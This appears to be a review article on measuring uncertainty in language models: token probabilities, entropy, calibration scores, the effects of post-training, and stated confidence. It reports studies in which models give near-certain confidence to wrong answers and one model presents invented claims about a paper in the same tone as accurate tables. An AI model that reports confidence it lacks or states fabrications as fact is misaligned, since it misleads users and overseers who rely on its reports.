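# Signs of confusion in language models: low confidence, contradictory answers and circular reasoning as measures of uncertainty

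## What would it mean for a language model to be confused?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Its answers are equally fluent whether or not they are well founded, so a reader cannot identify a guess by its style. Researchers therefore look for other signs: low probabilities for the words in an answer, a low number when someone asks the model to rate its confidence, contradictory answers to the same question, and circular reasoning. Most of this work is called "uncertainty quantification". People mainly use it to decide which answers to trust, though the same signs might also help explain a harmful action if the model took it after misreading its task.

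Confusion has no agreed technical definition. In ordinary speech, a confused person may have no settled answer, be torn between two, or have misunderstood the question. Each of these has a counterpart in language models. Because of how a model arrives at an answer, these counterparts produce different signs in its output, and some produce none.

### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. After "The capital of France is", almost all of the probability will sit on "Paris". The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer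 $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A two-token answer whose tokens had probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 thus has a probability of 0.45.

There are several ways to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same question gets more or less the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature changes how evenly those probabilities are spread. The program divides every score by the temperature before it applies the softmax, so a lower temperature gives the most probable tokens a larger share. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at temperature 1, they have 94% and 6% at temperature 0.5, and 67% and 33% at temperature 2. A user can therefore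 raise or lower the disagreement between repeated answers without changing anything in the model, which complicates treating that disagreement as a sign of confusion.

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. They generate the trace one token at a time, computing each token from the text so far. The finished trace often determines the answer. The answer may then have a probability of 99% given this trace, even though another sampled trace would have made a different answer just as probable.

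These probabilities measure how likely each token is to come next, not how likely the answer is to be true. A false answer can get a high probability because many people have made the same mistake in writing.

### Four conditions under one name

If neither the training data nor the conversation includes text about the bakery around the corner, a model lacks the knowledge to answer when it closes on Sundays. Many closing times are then plausible, and one would expect the probability to spread over them. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) describes this flatter output distribution as typical for questions beyond the model's knowledge. But if most bakeries in the training text close at the same hour, the model may give that hour every time.

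In a different condition, a model may give substantial probability to each of two competing answers. For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the training text contains the right answer, Canberra, and presumably also a good deal of careless writing that suggests Sydney. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "hesitation" for one outcome of this kind, in which a model gives a wrong answer with low certainty although it can produce the right one when the question is worded differently.

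Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", which has different answers in different countries. A follow-up question helps here, because knowing more about films would not tell the model which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, are ambiguous.

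The last condition is misreading the task. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, describe a model that receives a clear request for the best yoga class in New York, along with an irrelevant document about yoga classes in London. The model may respond by asking whether the user means London. This question reveals the misreading, but the model could just as easily have recommended a London class without comment.

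A formula from Kirchhof and colleagues makes the danger clearer. They write the probability of an output as an average over the tasks $t$ that the user might have in mind:

$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\, P(t \mid x)\, dt$$

A model's outputs should vary if it spreads its weight $P(t \mid x)$ over several tasks. But a model that has misread the request may put nearly all the weight on one wrong task. Its outputs can then be as certain and consistent as correct answers, so signs that rely on spread would not detect the misreading.

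A model's answers can also vary widely when it isn't confused. Asked to name an animal that lives in the desert, it may answer "camel" once and "scorpion" the next time, and both are right. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Nakov and Panov (2026) tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, using three versions of each of 539 questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one missing context needed to answer it. The uncertainty scores rose when a question had several right answers and fell when it lacked context, which is nearly the opposite of what a detector of confusion should do.

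### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians have long distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing being predicted. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of extra training would let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%.

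In theory the two add up. Imagine many versions of a model, with different parameters $\theta$, that all fit the training data. Write $H$ for entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread, and $I$ for mutual information, which here measures how much the versions disagree. Then

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta] + I[y; \theta \mid x]$$

where the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. If every version gives the coin 50%, the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If half the versions are sure of Canberra and half are sure of Sydney, it is all epistemic. The practical obstacle, as Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out, is that language models have far too many parameters for anyone to work out this range of versions properly.

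A missing fact and a pair of competing answers fit the epistemic label fairly well, since better training would settle both. An ambiguous question looks aleatoric, but the model can reduce the uncertainty by asking what the user meant. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that in a conversation the label depends on whether one plans to ask. They also show that specialists disagree about simple cases. On the Canberra and Sydney example, one school would find maximal epistemic uncertainty, because the versions disagree completely, while another would find almost none, because only two candidates remain. A misread task fits neither label, since the model may not be uncertain at all. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division "too crude" for language models, and that seems right for recognising confusion, though it is still useful to ask what would remove the uncertainty in any given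 answer.

### Sorting uncertainty by its remedy: ConfuseBench

Liu and colleagues built a test set, ConfuseBench, around that question. Its 650 cases come from five existing datasets, which cover factual questions, requests to an assistant and the use of software tools. It distinguishes three sources of uncertainty by what would help. In cases of document scarcity, the model needs to look something up, and in cases of query ambiguity, it needs to ask the user. In cases of limited capability, the model has the information it needs but still fails, so longer reasoning or a stronger model might help.

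To assign the labels, Liu and colleagues first gave a model the question together with documents that contained the answer. If it failed anyway, they attributed the failure to capability. If it succeeded, they removed some of the documents at random, added others, and attributed any new failure to document scarcity. For ambiguity, they started with questions that were already ambiguous or that GPT-4o had made ambiguous by removing details. They kept the ones that the model answered incorrectly without a clarification and correctly with one.

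The three sources only partly match the four conditions. Document scarcity corresponds to a lack of knowledge and query ambiguity to ambiguity, but limited capability covers competing answers, misread tasks and the inability to do the reasoning. The procedure also assumes that a model had no uncertainty if its answer was right, so it counts lucky guesses as certain.

Liu and colleagues then asked six models, the newest from 2024, to choose the remedy for each case. Average accuracy ranged from 41% for Llama-3-70B to 55% for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4o at 49%. A model that always chose "ask the user" would score 38%, because 250 of the 650 cases are ambiguous. Llama-3-70B came close to doing this. It identified 97% of the ambiguous cases but only 12% of those with missing documents and 2% of those beyond its ability. A model's own account of why it is uncertain was therefore poor evidence of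 the cause, at least in models of that generation.

Testing whether a remedy reduces a model's uncertainty may be a better way to find the cause than asking the model. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, a 2025 paper, measured uncertainty before and after clarifying the question. Uncertainty fell most for questions labeled ambiguous and least for knowledge gaps. But the drop on ambiguous questions varied from 67% in one comparison with Llama3-8B-Instruct to 28% in one with GPT-3.5.

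### Confusion and error

A language model can be uncertain about a right answer or certain about a wrong one. Simhi and colleagues looked for wrong answers given with high certainty in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it consistently gave the right answer to a direct question, then varied the prompt slightly until it gave a wrong one. They measured certainty in three ways and set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones. Even so, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers were classed as certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure, and many right answers were classed as uncertain.

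Misleading text can have the same effect. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked the model Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. On its own, it answered "Joe Biden", which was right when its training ended. When given a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump", and its scores for that answer were higher than its scores for Biden. It is debatable whether the model was confused, since it repeated a clear statement it had been given.

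### Why researchers need a proxy

Developers can read every number inside a network, but they can't observe a model's uncertainty because nothing marks which patterns of numbers amount to being unsure. Liang and colleagues define uncertainty as the spread of the model's "predictive state" and note that it "has no ground truth". Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this the "judge problem". When a model reports 80% confidence, it is unclear who decides whether 80% was the right amount.

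Researchers cannot observe confusion directly, so they use a proxy, which is nearly always whether the answer was correct. Of the 159 papers in the survey by Liang and colleagues, 146 test their measures this way. Researchers reason that an unsure model should be wrong more often, so a good measure of uncertainty should predict mistakes. But when a measure fails to flag a mistake, a test against correctness cannot show whether the measure missed the model's confusion or the model was not confused.

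Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, come as close as anyone to an exact standard for uncertainty. They simulate small worlds, such as one where reviewers accept or reject scientific papers, and show the model a memo with part of the relevant information. Because they wrote the rules of the world, they can calculate the exact probability of acceptance given the memo, say 0.860, and compare it with the probability the model reports. The exact probability shows how unsure a perfect forecaster would be with the same information. A matching answer doesn't establish that the model itself was unsure, since it could have reached that number by a lucky guess.

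### Four ways to score confidence

Researchers can test a confidence measure in different ways by comparing the confidence it assigns to each answer with whether that answer is correct. A measure that does well on one test may do badly on another.

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar confidence into bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. The Brier score works answer by answer. It takes the confidence $p_i$, subtracts the outcome $o_i$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and averages the squares:

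$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

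Take ten answers, six of them right, and three ways of assigning confidence:

| Confidence | Mean confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 90% for the right ones, 60% for the wrong ones | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

In the first row, the model's stated confidence is 90% and its accuracy is 60%, a gap of 0.30. Its Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Since every answer has the same confidence, ranking the answers by confidence separates correct from wrong ones no better than chance.

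The second row has a perfect ranking. Anyone who rejected all answers below 75% would keep the six right ones and drop the four wrong ones. Yet mean confidence is 78% against an accuracy of 60%, and the ECE has not improved at all. The answers at 90% were all right, a gap of 0.10, and those at 60% were all wrong, a gap of 0.60, which gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.30. (With all ten answers in a single bin, the ECE would be 0.18, so the choice of bins matters too.)

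The confidence scores in the third row are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the mistakes. Liang and colleagues make the same point in general terms. It is a good reason to distrust a claim that a model "knows what it doesn't know" when the only evidence is a low calibration error.

The Brier score depends on both properties, and over many answers it favors accurate confidence. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right half the time. If it reports 50% confidence, the penalty is 0.25 for every answer. If it reports 100%, the penalty is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, which averages 0.5. But when a single answer happens to be right, reporting 100% gets the lower penalty. It therefore takes many answers to show that a model's confidence is informative, and even then the result does not establish whether the model was confused on a particular occasion.

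## What do word probabilities reveal?

A model computes a probability for every token it writes, so anyone with access to these probabilities can measure uncertainty with almost no extra computation. Turning them into a score for the whole answer is harder. The common scores emphasise different things and can rank the same answers differently.

### From tokens to a score

If the three tokens of an answer had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.36. Further tokens can only lower it. A hundred tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.006, although the model strongly favored every one. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested a more elaborate score that also multiplies one confidence value per token. On science and mathematics questions with long answers, the score fell towards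 zero whether or not the answer was right.

The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives the length-normalised probability:

$$\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the token at position $t$. In the example, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. Many papers report its reciprocal, perplexity, which here is about 1.4 and rises as the model becomes less certain.

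Averaging token probabilities across a sentence can hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose the model gives a person's name a probability of 0.3 in a ten-token sentence and gives the other nine tokens 0.99 each. The length-normalised probability is 0.88, which is high even though the model was far from sure of the name.

All of these scores use only the tokens that the program picked. Token entropy also takes account of the alternatives:

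$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The result is 0 when one token is certain and, with natural logarithms, 0.69 when two tokens each have a probability of 50%. The margin is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the second most likely.

Entropy and margin can rank two cases differently by uncertainty. With two tokens at 50% each, the margin is 0 and the entropy is 0.69. If one token has 50% and ten others have 5% each, the margin rises to 0.45, which suggests less uncertainty, but the entropy rises to 1.84, which suggests more. Margin is better suited to confusion between two tokens with similar probabilities, and entropy to confusion spread across many tokens.

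### How well low probability predicts error

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, had ten instruction-tuned models each answer 500 questions from each of eight datasets. Another model judged which answers were wrong. Perplexity detected the wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.78 for Llama-3-8B, depending on the dataset, and 0.60 to 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. For Llama, this means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one has the lower perplexity 22% to 43% of the time.

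Villani and colleagues then built a score that compares an answer's average and highest entropy with the values typical of correct answers. For the same two models it reached 0.57 to 0.79 and 0.62 to 0.74, so the gain was small. It may also be slightly overstated, because they used the same 500 answers to set up and test the score. They acknowledge that no such score can detect an error if the model gives the wrong answer with high probability, because the entropies then look like those of a correct answer.

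### Low probability without doubt

The opposite mistake is to treat a low probability as a sign of doubt when it has another cause. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these replies have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, each looks doubtful even though the model is certain of the city. Adding up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing would solve this, but it requires first working out which answers those are.

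Splitting probability between wordings of the same answer can change which answer the model gives. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 24% to the token "Saint", 12% to "St" and 13% to "C", all of which can begin a correct answer. These add up to 49%, but greedy decoding picked "Mos", which began a wrong answer, because it was the most likely single token at 31%.

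Many tokens also have nothing to do with the facts. A chat model may open its reply with "Certainly" or "Sure", and having both options lowers the probability of the full reply even if the model would give the same answer either way. Researchers who study calibration therefore prefer multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter.

### What post-training does to the probabilities

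A base model is a model that has only learned to predict text. Post-training is further training that, among other things, steers the model towards answers people prefer. Base models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer a reason why training on text should have this effect.

Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on a certain kind of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Training on text penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation. With two possible answers, the average penalty is 0.696 at 70% confidence and 0.673 at 60%. Lowering the confidence would reduce the penalty, and training should make such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove parts of this argument and treat the rest as a conjecture. They expect the argument to hold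 only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

Post-training has other goals, none of which require that answers given a probability of 70% be right 70% of the time. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores better than one that admits when it doesn't know.

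OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found a higher calibration error after post-training, as Müller and colleagues recount. The same happens in newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models with downloadable weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by directly measuring the probabilities of the four answer letters.

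| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% | 69% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% | 79% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% | 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% | 83% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% | 58% | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% | 74% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

After post-training, every model was more accurate but worse calibrated, with calibration error rising by 0.158 on average. To test whether the chat format caused this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the post-trained models without the markers that separate user and model turns. The error still rose by 0.131, so most of the increase came from the training itself.

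Müller and colleagues found a more extreme version of the problem when they compared up to 20 models from five developers. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all of their probability on one letter for almost every question, though Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Müller and colleagues conclude that such scores have lost all information about which answers are right, and that no later adjustment can restore it. That seems too strong as a general claim, because small differences near 100% can still rank right answers above wrong ones. Perplexity also did better than chance on the instruction-tuned models that Villani and colleagues tested, although those models wrote out their answers instead of choosing a letter.

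Müller and colleagues let each reasoning model write its trace and then measured the probability of the final letter. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in the trace, and their probabilities collapsed in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options, and their probabilities stayed more spread out and were calibrated about as well as those of base models, or better. Qwen3 had done badly in the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, but there it had to give a letter immediately. This may explain the different results, since switching reasoning on can change the probability signal and even reverse it. Müller and colleagues suspect that the models differ because of their developers' training methods, but they could not test this without access to those methods.

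### Entropy spikes

A model's uncertainty varies widely from word to word within an answer. After "The capital of France", the word "is" is almost certain to follow, while the next word decides the answer. Yeom and colleagues plot the entropy of each token in a reply from Qwen3.5-9B, which is close to zero at most steps and spikes at a few. It spikes early on, where the model settles on Britain as the subject, and again later, where it picks the name "Nicola". They also cite earlier work in which about 20% of the tokens in reasoning traces had high entropy and determined the direction of the reasoning.

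A spike in entropy is a good sign that the model is choosing between continuations, but it does not reliably predict a wrong choice. Yeom and colleagues collected 500 full-sentence responses from Qwen3.5-9B and aligned them at the token where the answer itself begins. Entropy peaked there for both right and wrong answers. It was somewhat higher on average for wrong answers, but the two groups overlapped so much that the difference at that token was not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The highest spike in a response was also an unreliable guide to where the answer begins, falling exactly on that token in 20% of cases and within one token of it in 32%.

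Low entropy has its own ambiguity, since a model that is stuck repeating itself can also predict its next token with near certainty.

### When the right answer loses

A wrong answer does not prove that the model gave the right one no chance. Yeom and colleagues measured how much probability the right answer had at the moment a model began to write a wrong one. They gave nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models 3,000 factual questions each, all with short answers, so that the first token already started the answer. They then added up the probabilities of every first token that could begin an accepted wording of the right answer:

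$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} p(v \mid x)$$

$S$ is the set of those first tokens and $x$ is the question. A wrong answer counted as a "commitment failure" if the sum was at least 0.2. These failures made up 16% of the wrong answers from the smallest models and 47% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. The larger models made fewer mistakes overall, but a larger share of their mistakes were commitment failures.

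The 47% overstates how often a right answer competed with a wrong one. In about four fifths of the commitment failures, the model's first token matched the right answer and a later one did not. When the right answer was Adam Smith, for example, a model wrote "Adam Levine". All the probability on "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith, even if "Levine" was the more likely continuation from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this and separately analyse the remaining cases, in which the first token could not begin a right answer. Those made up only 3% to 10% of all wrong answers, but they are much better evidence of competition between answers.

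In these clearer cases, post-training made the models' choices more decisive. The average probability of the wrong first token rose with model size, from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned Qwen models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama models. In base models of the same sizes, it stayed at about 0.3. Large post-trained models can therefore give a wrong answer with considerable confidence while the right one still has substantial probability.

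The probability of the first token still gave some indication that an answer was wrong. In Qwen3.5-9B, the wrong tokens had an average probability of 0.44. Yeom and colleagues compared these cases with correct answers for which $P_{\text{mass}}$ was also at least 0.2, and there the likeliest wording of the right answer averaged 0.78. The comparison is loose because the 0.2 threshold includes both answers with 0.2 on the right wordings and answers with 0.95. $P_{\text{mass}}$ itself can't be used to detect wrong answers, because computing it requires knowing the right one.

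### Early commitment and lasting uncertainty

A reasoning trace contains hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the most informative ones may not be at the end. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that reasoning goes wrong in two ways. In a "committed failure", the model settles on a wrong path early, and its later tokens add little information about whether the answer will be wrong. In "persistent uncertainty", the model never settles on a path, and signs of trouble accumulate until the end.

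They tested this on 23 combinations of model and task, with problems in mathematics, science and programming. The models ranged from Qwen3.5-2B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each token they computed the entropy, the margin and three related measures, and took the average and the maximum of each over the first 128 tokens, the first 256, and so on up to 2,048. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these ten numbers whether the final answer would be wrong. They scored it by PR-AUC, which is high when a classifier finds many of the failures with few false alarms.

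Wrong answers often come with longer traces, and a model may keep writing after it has answered. Thoria and colleagues therefore removed everything after the final answer, so that this extra text could not be mistaken for a sign of uncertainty.

In 14 of the 23 combinations, which the authors call committed, the classifier did best with an early part of the trace. In the other nine, which they call persistent, the full trace did as well or better, apart from three borderline cases. They report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations. But they classed a combination as committed because an early part of the trace beat the full one, so those 14 successes follow largely from the definition. They also picked the best of up to six early cut-off points, which favors the early part. The average advantage was small, at 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in most of the 14 combinations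 the data were also compatible with no advantage.

The two labels describe a model's failures on a whole set of problems, so they cannot establish that a particular wrong answer came from early commitment. The same model can also fall under both labels. GPT-4o's failures were persistent on competition mathematics and weakly committed on graduate-level science questions. The term "persistent uncertainty" also overstates the result, which shows only that later tokens help to predict failure. That could be true even if the model's entropy stayed low for most of the trace.

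Other evidence supports the general idea that different parts of a trace carry different information. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared Qwen models given different kinds of post-training. In the model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, token confidence was almost the same at the start of right and wrong traces. It diverged quickly once the model had committed to a line of reasoning, so a score taken too early would have missed most of the difference in that model.

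Thoria and colleagues also compared token probabilities with agreement among 15 answers to the same question, which takes more compute to measure. On the science questions, agreement reached a PR-AUC of about 0.78, while the probabilities reached only about 0.42. Adding the probabilities to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045 in the three models they tested, but with only 198 questions, this gain could be due to chance.

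### Models that hide their probabilities

Many users of commercial models cannot compute any of these scores. When Thoria and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro provided probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and Claude models provided none. Twenty tokens are enough to compute the margin, but entropy also depends on the many unlikely tokens missing from the list.

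OpenAI's reasoning models give less access to token probabilities than GPT-4o does, according to developers who use them. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user writes that no reasoning model has offered these probabilities since o1-preview, the company's first. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message that GPT-5 models return: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" ("logprobs" are the logarithms of the probabilities). A third user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models return logprobs when reasoning is switched off. But those probabilities describe how the model answers without reasoning, and they may be a poor guide to its confidence when it reasons. To find out how sure such a model is after reasoning, developers have to ask it or compare several of its answers.

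## Can a model say how sure it is?

The simplest way to learn how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it. This takes one extra line in the prompt and works even with commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. The best recent models give informative confidence estimates on short questions. But a model may report 98% confidence both on a test where it is nearly always right and on one where it is often wrong.

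### Ways of asking

Most researchers ask for a percentage after the answer. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explains that 100 means certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asks for the probability of every option on multiple-choice questions, which can show how the model divides its doubt among the other answers. A model that reports 50% for Canberra as Australia's capital may give nearly all the rest to Sydney, or it may spread the rest across several cities.

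Another method is to have the model judge a proposed answer, as Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They showed a model a question and an answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and took the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. They also trained models to estimate, before answering, whether they would answer correctly. In large models, both estimates helped predict whether answers were correct, but the advance estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

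*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. The answer is equally likely to be true in both cases, so the difference in confidence can't come from the model's knowledge of the subject.

Models also express doubt in words, with phrases such as "I believe" or "I'm not certain". Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked only for numbers, because people from different cultures interpret such words differently. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, call hedging a weak signal, since a model can learn to add these phrases whether or not it knows the answer. The absence of hedging is no more reliable. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence,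 and Confident Wrong*, describes a conversation in which Anthropic's model Fable 5 presented accurate tables along with three invented claims about a research paper, with no obvious difference in tone. (Hedging inside a reasoning trace is a separate matter, because the model may still resolve the doubt before it answers.)

### The report is generated text too

A model writes a confidence report the same way it writes an answer, one token at a time. If it writes "Canberra" and then adds a percentage, nothing automatically copies the probability of "Canberra" into the text. The network can use its internal activations from earlier tokens to choose the percentage, and experiments on those activations can test whether it does. But it could also write "95%" because the question looks easy, or because high numbers usually follow answers in its training text.

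The confidence levels that models report look partly like a habit. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%. Most stated confidence levels were one of a few high values, for both wrong and right answers.

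Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten fairly small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models had to make these predictions without any reasoning, which is probably close to the hardest case for stated confidence.

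### Short questions with known answers

Larger models do much better when they can report their confidence along with an answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions, which they kept private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter of the questions require imagining a physical scene, and another quarter require a precise calculation. The rest ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something the model could hardly know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

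A random guesser who always reports 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score among the models, at 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

The random guesser is a weak comparison because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. A stronger one is the score a model would have got by reporting its own average accuracy every time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time, so a constant report of 76% would have scored 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18. Its actual score was lower, at 0.103, so its confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 83% of the time and would have scored 0.14 with a constant report, but it improved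 on that by less than Claude did. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and would have scored 0.25 by always reporting that figure, far better than its actual score.

Some of the improvement may come from recognising the type of question. A model can improve by reporting low confidence on every question about Madrid kiosks, even if it can't identify which of its other answers are wrong.

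On these unknowable questions, the better models tended to report 25% confidence, though they guessed right considerably more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues class this as underconfidence. But their prompt had told the models that 25 means guessing, and the models were guessing, so the answer seems right as a report of not knowing. It looks like an error only when compared with how often the models were correct.

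### Finding facts in documents

Sánchez gave six leading models 41 questions about an invented collection of financial documents. The models had tools for searching the collection, and each question required them to combine facts from several places. Each model attempted every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full collection, and reported its confidence from 0 to 100.

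When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. With the full collection, it reported at least 90% confidence in 118 answers, with an average of 98.4%, and 81% of those were right. Four of the other five answers were wrong, so confidence below 90% was informative but very rare.

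The same model also reported an average confidence of 98% on a simple quiz about charts, where it got 97% right. It would have seemed well calibrated if tested only on that quiz. Fable 5 reported a wider range of confidence levels. When it was given only the relevant documents, its answers at 90% or above had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 95% of them were right. But only 13 of the 20 answers it rated at 80% to 89% were right.

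The automatic grader probably made the models look more overconfident than they were. It marked some right answers as wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When Sánchez applied a more tolerant rule, 46 of nearly 1,500 grades changed from wrong to right. This many corrections would close the gap for GPT-5.6-sol only if most of them were to that model's grades.

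The grading affects another result more. In the full collection, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%, and a provisional regrading lowers this to about 50%. Even after the regrading, a rule that accepts every answer with a stated confidence of at least 80% would let through about half of the mistakes.

### Predicting success on open problems

A model can also estimate its chance of solving a problem before it starts work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then gave a probability for each and spent almost three weeks on them, using web search, computation and many copies of itself in parallel.

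Khaitan and colleagues excluded eight conjectures that had already been solved and five whose wording was faulty. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. Its average forecast had been 62%, or about 54 solutions.

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
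| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

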